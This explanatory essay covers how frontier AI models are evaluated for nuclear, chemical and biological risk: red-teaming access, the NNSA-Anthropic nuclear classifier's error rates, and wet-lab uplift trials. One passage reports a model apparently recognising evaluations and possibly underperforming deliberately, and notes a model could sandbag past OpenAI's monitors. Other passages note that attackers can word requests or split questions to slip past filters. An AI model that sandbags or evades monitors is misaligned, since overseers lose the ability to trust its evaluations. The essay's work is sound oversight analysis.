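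In the preliminary findings, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of requests in one test of hazardous requests when the outer biology filters were switched off. Earlier OpenAI models that SecureBio had tested before release had refused every request under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full production safeguards always refused every request, so the fault was in an inner layer of protection. That layer matters because OpenAI may turn off the outer filters for trusted customers, and an attacker may find a way past them.

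Because of its experience with OpenAI's models, SecureBio could see that 2.1% was worse than before, whereas a newcomer might have assumed it was normal for a model without its filters. If OpenAI had offered access only in the last few days before launch, SecureBio could have reported the fault but probably not confirmed that it was fixed.

Working closely with a company also has drawbacks. Anthropic gave the government testers its records of known weaknesses so that they could concentrate on promising areas. This saves time, but it may also steer them towards dangers the company has already thought of. It would make sense for a few testers to work without seeing the company's documents. A government institute also has some reason to stay on good terms with a developer that can end a voluntary arrangement, and the institute has more to lose the longer the relationship lasts.

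### How much a clean result proves

If a weapons specialist gets a correct and detailed answer about a problem that should stop an attacker, the model can produce that answer, even if it fails in later attempts. This result doesn't establish how much uplift the model gives a particular kind of person. A novice might not get the same help, because the specialist knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer.

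A test that finds no dangerous answers is much harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one attempt out of 100. A tester who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 60% chance (0.99^50) of seeing no dangerous answer, and would need roughly 300 attempts to bring that chance down to 5%. As a rule of thumb, after *n* attempts without a dangerous answer, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. So 300 such attempts are compatible with a rate of almost 1%, and at that rate an attacker who also made 300 attempts would very probably get a dangerous answer.

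Skill matters as well as time because real attempts are not independent. A good tester who learns from each refusal and changes approach may achieve as much in 50 attempts as someone else does in thousands, while asking the same question 300 times reveals little more than asking it once. The expertise needed also depends on the weapon, since a virologist is a poor judge of nerve agents. A nuclear weapons designer may not know how to get past a model's refusals, so a good team needs people who know the model as well as people who know the weapon.

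Even the best team can find only what its access to a model allows. Testers need a version with reduced safeguards to measure a model's knowledge, and NIST didn't say in its 2026 announcement which models CAISI received in that form. Testers who get an early version may also miss abilities that the company adds later, such as searching the web or working on a task for hours.

A newer difficulty is that the model may notice it is being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor, according to extracts from OpenAI's card in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Some of its biology scores also fell slightly, and Mowshowitz worries that it may have underperformed deliberately. OpenAI had already found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without being caught by OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade the monitors in those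 experiments, so the results show an ability and are not evidence that it held back on biology of its own accord. Still, an expert who gets a poor answer now has to consider whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

A statement that government experts found no serious risk is therefore nearly impossible to evaluate without details of the tests. Those tests could have been a year's work by 30 cleared scientists using a model without safeguards, or an afternoon's work with the public product.

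### The case for secret results, and its limits

The case for secrecy is strongest for nuclear weapons, and only partly for legal reasons. A list of the questions that a model answered correctly would confirm the answers for anyone who could ask the model the same questions. A list of its mistakes would also help a weapons programme by showing which approaches to abandon. Even one-word verdicts could reveal information over time. If the NNSA publicly cleared five models and then said nothing about a sixth, people would infer that the sixth had failed and start asking it about nuclear weapons.

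The law restricts publication less in chemistry and biology, but a report could still show an attacker which model is most useful or describe a weakness that the company has not yet fixed. Companies also have their own reasons to want discretion. Anthropic gave the testers unprotected models and internal documents, and it would probably have shared less if it had expected them to publish what they saw.

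These reasons apply to the content of the tests, but much less to the testers' time, skill and access, which outsiders most need to know about. SecureBio published its dates, the versions it received and its main scores. It also stated that OpenAI had suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability but had left the choice of methods to SecureBio. Governments can publish such details too. In December 2026 UK AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, a full paper on a hacking test that names the models and states that their cyber safeguards were off. A simulated computer network is safer to write about than a pathogen, but stating whether the safeguards were on would be just as harmless in a biological test.

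| Test | Dates | Access | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA, nuclear tests of Claude 3 and 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 to February 2025, as planned | Top secret environment; safeguard setting unknown | None |
| CAISI and UK AISI, Anthropic's safeguards | Before and after release; total length unknown | From unprotected to fully protected versions | Weaknesses found, in the company's account |
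| UK AISI, hacking test of GPT-6.2 Astra | Published 1 December 2026 | Cyber safeguards off | Full paper |
| SecureBio, biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra | 26 October to 13 November 2026 | Versions with and without safeguards | Scores and a technical report |

The public can learn how thorough a secret test was only if the agency that ran it says so. An agency might object that admitting a test was limited would tell attackers which model to try, but this seems a weak reason for silence because attackers can easily try several models.

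Outsiders already check what companies write about their own tests. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three unusually detailed reports with STREAM, a framework for reporting chemical and biological tests. They argue that publishing such documentation builds trust and lets third parties review the methods. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a research centre unrelated to CAISI, examined how transparent and verifiable the cards are. Such reviews cannot assess a test that a company mentions only in passing.

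The reviewers would need clearances for the parts that must stay secret. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that independent, federally funded research centres check the NSA's assessments under the June 2026 order. The same centres could examine the NNSA's tests. Their staff could read the questions and answers in a secure building, then tell the public only whether the testers had enough time, the right specialists and a model with its safeguards removed.

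## The nuclear classifier built by Anthropic and the NNSA

The NNSA's tests of Claude led to a classifier that sorts conversations on nuclear topics into concerning and benign. Anthropic and the NNSA announced it in August 2025, after a year of red-teaming. The findings of the red-teaming remain secret, but Anthropic published the classifier's test scores and a short account of how it performed on real conversations. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* offers the project as a "blueprint" that other developers could follow with the NNSA.

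Unlike the red-teaming, the classifier is meant to spot users who may be trying to build a weapon, whether or not Claude could help them. Anthropic describes it as a way to identify misuse and doesn't say that it blocks replies.

### How the two sides built it

The NNSA first drew on the red-teaming to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon rather than about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, so engineers without clearances could learn what to look for without learning classified information.

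Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published the indicators. In a hypothetical example, a student asks why power reactors run on enriched uranium, and someone else asks how to enrich it further without inspectors noticing. A keyword search would treat the questions alike because both mention enrichment. A useful indicator would need to detect the second person's wish to avoid inspection.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, which Anthropic compares to an email spam filter. Such a filter typically scores each item and flags those that score above a cut-off its owner chooses. A lower cut-off catches more real cases but also flags more innocent people. Anthropic didn't publish its cut-off.

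To test the classifier, Anthropic used examples supplied by the NNSA to generate several hundred synthetic prompts, some concerning and some benign (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which confirmed that the scores matched the prompts' correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using the agency's feedback, and the two repeated the process.

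### Why they used made-up prompts

Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so NNSA specialists could not test the classifier by reading a few thousand real chats, marking the worrying ones and comparing their marks with the classifier's. The NNSA could have written test questions instead, but giving Anthropic the most revealing ones it knew of might have disclosed classified information.

A synthetic prompt avoids both problems. No user wrote it, so the NNSA can read it. Anthropic produced it from material its staff already had permission to see, so it shouldn't contain any secrets. The NNSA then only has to say whether the prompt is concerning. This is much safer than grading Claude's answers, because the NNSA's judgment of a prompt mostly repeats what is already on the list.

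Because the NNSA's indicators shaped the classifier and the NNSA's examples shaped the prompts, a high score mainly shows that the classifier applies the agency's guidance consistently. If the NNSA left a dangerous topic off the list, perhaps because naming it would reveal sensitive information, the prompts would probably leave it out too, and the omission wouldn't lower the score.

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the final scores came from new prompts. If engineers scored the classifier on the same prompts they had used to fix its mistakes, the results would overstate its accuracy.

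The NNSA could avoid much of this by keeping a second set of prompts secret. Its specialists could run the classifier on them in a classified environment, as they did with Claude itself, and tell Anthropic only the score. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has announced such a test.

### What the test scores mean

The classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, labelled the other 5.2% as benign, and flagged none of the benign prompts. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. Axios at first reported that the 5.2% were benign conversations the tool had labelled harmful, and later corrected the story.

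Anthropic didn't publish how many of the prompts were concerning, but the three percentages are enough to work it out. None of the following arithmetic is Anthropic's. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a missed concerning prompt. Errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of concerning ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8/5.2) were concerning. In a set of 300, that means about 81 benign prompts and 219 concerning ones, of which the classifier missed 11. The percentages fit a total of about 312 to 320 slightly better, with 12 missed, but this hardly changes the results below.

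The 96% accuracy figure is misleading because real traffic has a very different mix of benign and concerning conversations from Anthropic's test. A useless classifier that labelled everything benign would have scored only 27% on the test, but it would score 99.99% on a million real conversations of which 100 were concerning. The detection rate and the false positive rate (the share of benign conversations that the classifier flags) are much more informative than overall accuracy.

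Both of these rates are uncertain. Missing 11 of 219 weapons queries is compatible with a true detection rate of roughly 91% to 97%. The uncertainty about false positives matters more. Finding none in 81 benign prompts gives 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3.6%, or one benign conversation in 28, because a classifier with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of labelling all 81 correctly (0.964^81). That limit holds only if the made-up prompts resemble what people really type.

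### Why rare cases produce so many false alarms

Suppose Claude's users have a million conversations about nuclear topics, and 100 of them are concerning. (The 100 is invented, since nobody has published the real number.) The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. At a false positive rate of 3.6%, it would also flag about 36,000 harmless conversations, so only about one in 380 flagged conversations would be concerning. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 1,000 harmless conversations.

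The last column of the table gives how many benign prompts the classifier would have to label without error to establish, with 95% confidence, that its true false positive rate was that low.

| True false positive rate | False alarms per million conversations | Real cases caught | Alarms that are real | Error-free benign prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | About 36,000 | 95 | 1 in 380 | 81 |
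| 1% | About 10,000 | 95 | 1 in 106 | 300 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 95 | 1 in 12 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 95 | 1 in 2 | 30,000 |

The true rate could be far below 3.6%, but the test was too small to show whether it is. A larger test seems feasible. Claude could write 3,000 benign prompts quickly, and the NNSA would need to check only a sample, since most harmless questions about reactors or radiotherapy are easy to recognise.

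If a reviewer spent five minutes on each false alarm, 36,000 would take 3,000 hours and 1,000 would take about 83. Each false alarm also reduces an innocent user's privacy, because a person or another automated system looks more closely at their chat. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms for every real one may start dismissing all alarms.

Anthropic uses a second check, which can reduce the load considerably. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real cases (these percentages are also invented), the 36,000 false alarms would fall to about 360, alongside 90 real cases.

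### What happened on real conversations

Anthropic deployed the classifier as an "experimental addition" to its safeguards, using it to monitor an undisclosed share of Claude traffic. Anthropic says the classifier performed well, although real conversations were "more complex and surprising" than the test prompts.

In one example of a mistake, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news, after events in the Middle East brought renewed attention to nuclear weapons. Anthropic's second step, hierarchical summarisation, reviews several flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that these were harmless. This is decent evidence for using two steps. It also means that the false positive rate on real traffic is above zero, and that false alarms may come in bursts. A reviewing team big enough for an ordinary week might not cope during a nuclear crisis,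 when careful review would matter most.

The second step reviews only conversations that the classifier has flagged, so it can correct false alarms but can't catch conversations the classifier missed. The classifier might never flag someone who splits a weapons project into questions that each look like coursework.

Anthropic's example of a successful catch comes from its own red-teamers, who were running routine tests with deliberately concerning prompts. The classifier flagged their prompts. The testers didn't know it was in service, so they couldn't choose prompts to make it look good, but they also weren't trying to evade it. A serious attacker would probably assume that someone was watching and disguise the questions. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the classifier caught or missed, and it doesn't report catching an outside user who was trying to build a weapon.

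Anthropic has not published error rates for real traffic. Its staff could estimate the false positive rate by counting the flagged conversations that turned out to be harmless. Missed cases are much harder to count. In the hypothetical million conversations, about five concerning ones would be among the more than 960,000 that the classifier labelled benign. A reviewer picking at random from these would have to read nearly 200,000 to find one. Planting test conversations in live traffic would be more practical, and the red-teamers more or less did this by accident. Anthropic could do it on purpose with disguised prompts and publish the share that the classifier caught.

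The share of traffic that Anthropic monitors matters as much as the detection rate. If it monitored one conversation in ten, chosen at random, the classifier would catch about nine or ten of the 100 concerning conversations instead of 95. Someone who held ten concerning conversations would still have about a 63% chance of triggering at least one alarm. That calculation treats the conversations as independent, but an attacker who finds a wording that evades the classifier can use it again.

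Even an accurate classifier cannot catch misuse in traffic it does not screen, and gaps in coverage can be large. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The nuclear classifier was not involved.

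### What the classifier might overlook

*Fission for Algorithms* (AI Now Institute, 2025), by Heidy Khlaaf and a co-author, argues against using generative AI to write the safety documents that nuclear plants need for a licence. Although the paper is about licensing, some of its objections also apply to Anthropic's classifier.

The report says that people expect nuclear systems to be 95% to 99% reliable, and that language models fall far short. The classifier's detection rate of 94.8% is just under that range. The comparison is loose, because a failed safety system can cause a reactor accident directly, whereas a missed conversation leads to a weapon only if Claude gives useful help and the user can get fissile material. The report's warning about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over other information, seems more relevant. A reviewer who hears that the classifier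 is 96% accurate may stop worrying about anything it labels benign.

Khlaaf and her co-author also warn that attackers can word their requests to get past a model's filters, and could extract sensitive data about enrichment or the nuclear fuel cycle. They are referring to models for the nuclear industry. Westinghouse, which builds reactors, has trained one on its own proprietary data. A general model like Claude probably contains much less such data, so the most damaging nuclear conversation might take place with a specialised model that Anthropic doesn't run. The classifier also can't monitor models that people run on their own computers.

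This also raises a doubt about the NNSA's list. If Claude had little sensitive nuclear knowledge in 2024, the specialists would have had few dangerous answers to learn from, however good their questions were. The list would then be based more on their general expertise than on the year of red-teaming. I think it could still be useful, because a question can reveal what someone is trying to do even when the model has no good answer.

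A model can also be a concern without access to secrets, since the Princeton student in Zhang and Henderson's account needed only public information for his bomb design. Anthropic justifies the tool by arguing that models need closer monitoring as they become more capable. On that view, it makes sense to build the monitoring before a model can give dangerous help.

It is also unclear whether the indicators cover the right threats. Anthropic says they are for recognising conversations about weapons development. In a series of workshops in 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, asked nuclear security experts which outcomes they considered most severe. Its *Research Update* (2026) lists two: the theft of nuclear material that someone could use in a device, and the sabotage of a nuclear facility. The first mainly means the theft of at least 2 kg of plutonium,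 or of enriched uranium containing at least 5 kg of uranium-235.

The Forum had deliberately left weapons design out of the workshops because progress on it is hard without classified information, so the experts' answers don't show that design is unimportant. But they do suggest that a classifier for weapons design could miss someone planning a theft, who would want to know about a facility's layout, transport schedules and security systems and might never ask about nuclear physics. The experts worried that AI could piece such details together from scattered public sources. The Forum's report also notes that knowledge that is harmful by itself is difficult to identify in this field. A classifier for theft or sabotage would therefore be harder to build than one for weapons design, since many of the questions would resemble those about any other guarded site.

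The Forum suggests that it may be better to focus on testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites than on AI models, because access to material is the main obstacle. Site security seems like the right first priority. But the classifier is cheap by comparison, and it might alert someone to a plot that the guards at a nuclear site don't know about.

### Whether other companies adopted it

Anthropic said in August 2025 that it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members also include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool.

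No public evidence has turned up that any other developer has adopted the classifier. The Forum's update, published five months after the offer, mentions classifiers that "flag keywords" as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's account, but it doesn't name a company that uses one. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the page for its work on nuclear risks, says that the Forum publishes material on this subject only after careful expert review, so another company could have adopted the classifier without any public notice. Companies usually like to publicise their safety measures, though, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no other company has adopted it.

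OpenAI has separate access to the government's nuclear specialists through a partnership with the US national laboratories, announced in early 2025. OpenAI expected the partnership to lead to wider safety collaborations on CBRN risks, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI announces US National Laboratories partnership*. Those might include monitoring, but the announcement doesn't mention a nuclear classifier.

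Adopting the tool may also be harder than the spokesperson suggested. Anthropic can explain its method to a competitor, but a new classifier needs the indicators, and it is unclear whether the NNSA lets Anthropic share them. Under Anthropic's "blueprint", each developer works with the NNSA, so every adopter would also need some of the agency's time to check labels. The Forum's update describes "substantial uncertainty" about which further measures are needed and whether the AI industry or the nuclear industry should put them in place. A company that wanted to wait could easily cite that uncertainty as its reason.

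### The break with Washington in 2026

Six months after the announcement, an unrelated dispute put the partnership in doubt. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it to fire weapons without human involvement or to conduct mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026).

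Soon afterwards, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026). Agencies had six months to phase the technology out. Anthropic's part in the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to research at all 17 national laboratories, was also at stake.

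Some cooperation continued after the order. By May, the Commerce Department had an updated testing agreement with Anthropic. On 27 August, six months after the president's order, a judge sided with the company in its dispute with the military. A week later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signalled that relations had improved, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Back in Trump's Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA appears to have said publicly whether their nuclear work stopped during those months or is going on now.

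Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the government, since it works on the company's own traffic, but keeping it up to date would be harder. The indicators come from tests of models more than two years old, and newer versions of Claude can do far more. Anthropic's public documents reveal little about what has changed. The opening summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, lists biology and cybersecurity as examples of areas with extra safeguards. It doesn't mention nuclear topics, though they may belong to the same group.

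*Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company was hiring its own analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm. These analysts could review alarms, write better test prompts and notice when users try a new approach. But they cannot lawfully check the list of indicators against the classified information behind it unless the NNSA takes part.

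## Laboratory experiments with volunteers

Expert tests and classifiers work on text, so they cannot show whether a beginner with a chatbot could carry out the physical steps of making a weapon. To study that, researchers run uplift studies in laboratories with volunteers who have little or no training. The volunteers work with harmless materials on tasks that stand in for the steps a real attacker would need. Researchers call these studies wet-lab trials because the volunteers handle liquids and living cells. Only a few results are public.

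### The Los Alamos and OpenAI study

In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a joint experiment that they planned to run with GPT-4o, a model that handles speech and images as well as text. The laboratory's scientists published the results 17 months later. By then they had switched to o1, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe problems in early sessions, when volunteers used a multimodal version of ChatGPT that took in video and sound as well as text. Volunteers found the interface distracting and mostly fell back on text, although the scientists had expected beginners to prefer spoken and visual instructions. The model also kept describing controls that the equipment didn't have, such as confidently telling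 a volunteer to press a red button that didn't exist. Using o1 in its "deep research" mode seemed to fix this, although volunteers complained that its long answers slowed them down.

The final experiment had ten participants, all laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience. Five, chosen at random, could use o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. They worked separately while an observer watched.

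The volunteers had to make harmless *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, the substance the body turns into insulin. On the first day they put a ready-made ring of DNA into the bacteria. The ring carried resistance to an antibiotic, so only bacteria that had taken up the ring would grow overnight on a plate containing the antibiotic. On the second day they grew more of these bacteria and switched on proinsulin production. On the third day they collected the cells for mass spectrometry, a technique that identifies molecules by their mass. Anyone who failed could try once more.

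Most failures came on the second day. On the first attempt, all five ChatGPT users and four of the five people in the internet group completed day one, but only three ChatGPT users and one person in the internet group completed day two. Those four went on to finish.

| Result | With ChatGPT | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.52 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.0 |
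| Mass spectrometry confirmed proinsulin | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 |

In the published text, one more member of the internet group succeeded on a second attempt, but the table shows two. The table is probably right, because the text also gives the group's final total as three.

In each group, one person who appeared to have finished had made no detectable proinsulin. In the ChatGPT group, this was one of the three people who had finished on the first attempt. Counting only confirmed results, two people in the ChatGPT group and one in the other group succeeded on the first attempt.

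Staff also helped volunteers who were stuck, for example by suggesting how to word another prompt, and gave brief guidance before second attempts. Both groups could get this help, which a lone attacker would not have. It probably also narrowed the gap between the groups' results, since a volunteer without ChatGPT could get a missing step from a scientist instead.

Los Alamos paid for the work through its internal research programme and a fellowship for the lead author. OpenAI did not fund the study, but it supplied access to ChatGPT, and two of its staff gave technical advice. The laboratory published a pass or fail result for every participant on every day, which is far more than the public has seen from the NNSA's tests of Claude.

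### Why five people in each group cannot settle it

The difference between three successes with ChatGPT and one without it could be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability (the p-value) of a gap at least that large if ChatGPT made no difference.

Four people finished on the first attempt. If ChatGPT made no difference, the same four would have finished in either group, and chance alone determined how many of them were assigned to each. There are 210 ways to pick four people out of ten, and in 110 of those, at least three of the four are in the same group. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap at least this large more than half the time (p = 110/210, or about 0.52).

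Researchers conventionally want a p-value below 0.05, and few results can meet this threshold with five people per group. The only ones in ChatGPT's favour that would are five successes against one (p = 0.048), four against none and five against none.

Now suppose that ChatGPT really does raise a beginner's chance of finishing from 20% to 60%, which would be a huge effect. A study with five people per group would get a significant result only about 14% of the time. To have an 80% chance of one, it would need about 27 people in each group. (These calculations use the published counts. Romero-Severson and colleagues give no p-values and state only that the study was too small for significant results.)

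The paper describes its results as "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring", but they are just as consistent with no uplift and do not rule out that ChatGPT hindered the volunteers.

### Whether careful observation is enough

The scientists do want a bigger sample to some extent, but their main argument is that formal significance testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because volunteers vary so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because success is so hard to measure. They would rather record each kind of mistake at each stage of the work, and they give notes on how people use the model the same weight as the success counts. They also point out that nobody currently uses these studies to get a single yes-or-no answer.

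The invented red buttons are their best example. No success rate would have revealed them, and they suggest a possible safeguard, which is to have models refuse specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. (That would also annoy a great many students.)

Watching someone use a model can't show what they would have done without it. If a volunteer gets stuck, asks ChatGPT and carries on, an observer can't tell whether they would have found the answer in a video ten minutes later. Only a comparison group working without the model can show that, and it has to be large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation for any difference between the groups. Variation between volunteers is a good reason to assign them at random and recruit more of them, rather than give up on the comparison.

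Many readers will remember "three against one" and forget the caveat. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, recommends stating clearly what an uplift experiment does and doesn't have the statistical power to show, particularly when money is short and the sample is small. Los Alamos did this in its summary. A company deciding whether to release a model still needs a yes or no from these studies, though regulators may not.

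The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that a large study is more likely to catch important behaviour, and they want a consortium to run one. As a rule of thumb, if a determined attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they would start with at least 100 people in the group using AI. The rule is strange, because an attacker's persistence has little to do with how many volunteers are needed to detect a difference, but it would produce a group 20 times the size of theirs.

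### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of roughly that size, which had ended before the Los Alamos paper came out. In the trial, 153 beginners worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It was run by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose researchers called it the largest and longest of its kind in February 2026.

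Most of the volunteers were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory methods. Everyone first had four hours of training in using chatbots. The organisers then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone on laptops that blocked AI tools. The models ran without safety classifiers.

The five tasks imitated the main steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Volunteers had to measure small volumes accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The tasks were separate and used unrelated materials, so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. Volunteers got a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose the right supplies from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff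 who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so.

The trial had too few successes to show whether chatbots help. Its results fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, but the work turned out to be much harder than any of them expected. If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

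Other results point to a modest benefit:

- In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group got there about six days sooner.
- The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four tasks.
- A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

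The 21 steps are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone who never starts a task fails every step in it, so a small early lead carries through to the end. The researchers also chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which they disclose. Still, nearly all the results point in the same direction, so it is fairer to conclude that the AI helped a little, by an uncertain amount, than that it didn't help.

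The trial also suggests why the models helped so little. Volunteers could get good step-by-step instructions from the models for growing cells. For the DNA task, they needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend the right fragments, but the models often made mistakes that a beginner had little chance of noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to show than to describe. Over the weeks, people without the models became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people with the models became less convinced that it did.

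| | Los Alamos and OpenAI | Active Site |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 10 | 153 |
| Time | About three days per attempt, two attempts | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Models | o1 | Anthropic's Claude 4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and others |
| Task | Make bacteria produce proinsulin | Five tasks modelled on building a virus |
| Finished with AI | 3 of 5 at first, 4 of 5 after two attempts | 4 of 77 (core tasks) |
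| Finished without AI | 1 of 5 at first, 3 of 5 after two attempts | 5 of 76 (core tasks) |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded the study with two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The funders had no authority over the design, but the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, and staff from six AI companies helped design or run the study. The AI industry therefore helped pay for the best public evidence on its own products, and no government laboratory ran the study. The safeguards against bias are good. Active Site registered its main outcome before the trial began and its analysis plan before anyone knew which volunteers had used AI, and it published a headline result that does not strongly support either alarm or complacency.

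### Choosing a task of the right difficulty

The two trials had opposite problems. Romero-Severson and colleagues want a task that almost nobody can finish without AI, because if most of the comparison group succeeds, AI can add little to the success rate. Their own task was too easy by that standard, although the help from staff makes it hard to know by how much. Active Site's core tasks were so difficult that almost nobody finished them with or without AI, which also makes uplift hard to detect.

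Experts are also bad at predicting how hard a task will be. Active Site expected beginners to fail at cell culture because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded. This suggests that some of the tacit knowledge that is supposed to stop amateurs is already available online, with or without a chatbot.

The Los Alamos scientists propose making a realistic task harder with time limits, missing supplies or mislabelled samples. Another remedy is to score partial progress, as Active Site did. This provides more information from each volunteer, but it is unclear how much partial progress should count. Someone who gets two thirds of the way to making a virus still doesn't have one, though a real attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks.

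Neither trial included getting materials or setting up a laboratory, and both used stand-ins for a real weapon. A large effect would therefore not prove that a beginner could carry out an attack. AI might also help a trained biologist, who can tell a good answer from a bad one, even if the trials showed only a small effect.

Laboratory trials also suit biology much better than nuclear weapons, because volunteers cannot practise on a harmless version of the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of a pre-release model with ordinary internet access across four CBRN domains. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people, vetted them by hand, and ended up with 527 usable "red teams". They also tried to balance the groups by experience with chatbots. In biology, *LLM Novice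 Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study that used computer tasks instead of laboratory work. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds did longer programming tasks. Computer work is cheaper and safer to study, but it does not test manual laboratory skills.

### What the researchers themselves find difficult

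Much of what people learn from running these trials is never published. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one, in fields from biology to education. RAND, an American research institute, led the project and published the first version of the paper in March 2026. The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them on biology. Three of the studies will probably never be published because of commercial or security concerns, so the public record has gaps that outsiders can't correct for.

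The group is small and somewhat closely connected. One of the lead researchers on the Active Site trial also co-wrote the interview study. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company and only one for a government. Signature Science (2026), a contractor that designs laboratory uplift tests in biology and chemistry, announced that one of its staff had taken part.

The most distinctive problem the interviewees describe is that an AI system, unlike a drug in a trial, can change during the study. A company can update its model or tighten its filters without telling anyone. One interviewee noticed the same model refusing more requests than it had when the team designed the experiment. If everyone in the AI group gets an update at once, the comparison between the groups still holds, but the result describes a mixture of models. A mild form of this happened at Active Site, where volunteers got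 GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The interviewees want developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, and a testing agreement between a company and a government body could easily include that guarantee.

Finding a comparison group that works without AI is also getting harder. Search engines now put AI answers at the top of the page, and volunteers assigned to work without AI can use a chatbot at home. Active Site blocked AI tools on its laptops and phones, but four of the 76 people in its internet group still reported occasional use. Excluding those four didn't change the conclusions. In other fields, people have begun refusing to work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, could no longer trust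 its trial with software developers, mainly because so many declined to take part on those terms. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed. Biology students who have used chatbots throughout their degree may soon be just as reluctant to take part.

It is also unclear whom the volunteers should represent. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they use students, whose motives and patience are different. Volunteers' skill with AI also matters. An interviewee from an AI company thought that a complete novice would show little uplift, but that the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. Active Site found no link between how heavily people used the models and whether they succeeded at cell culture, which is some evidence against this view. But people can use a model heavily without using it skilfully, and a four-hour course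 is too short to make them experts.

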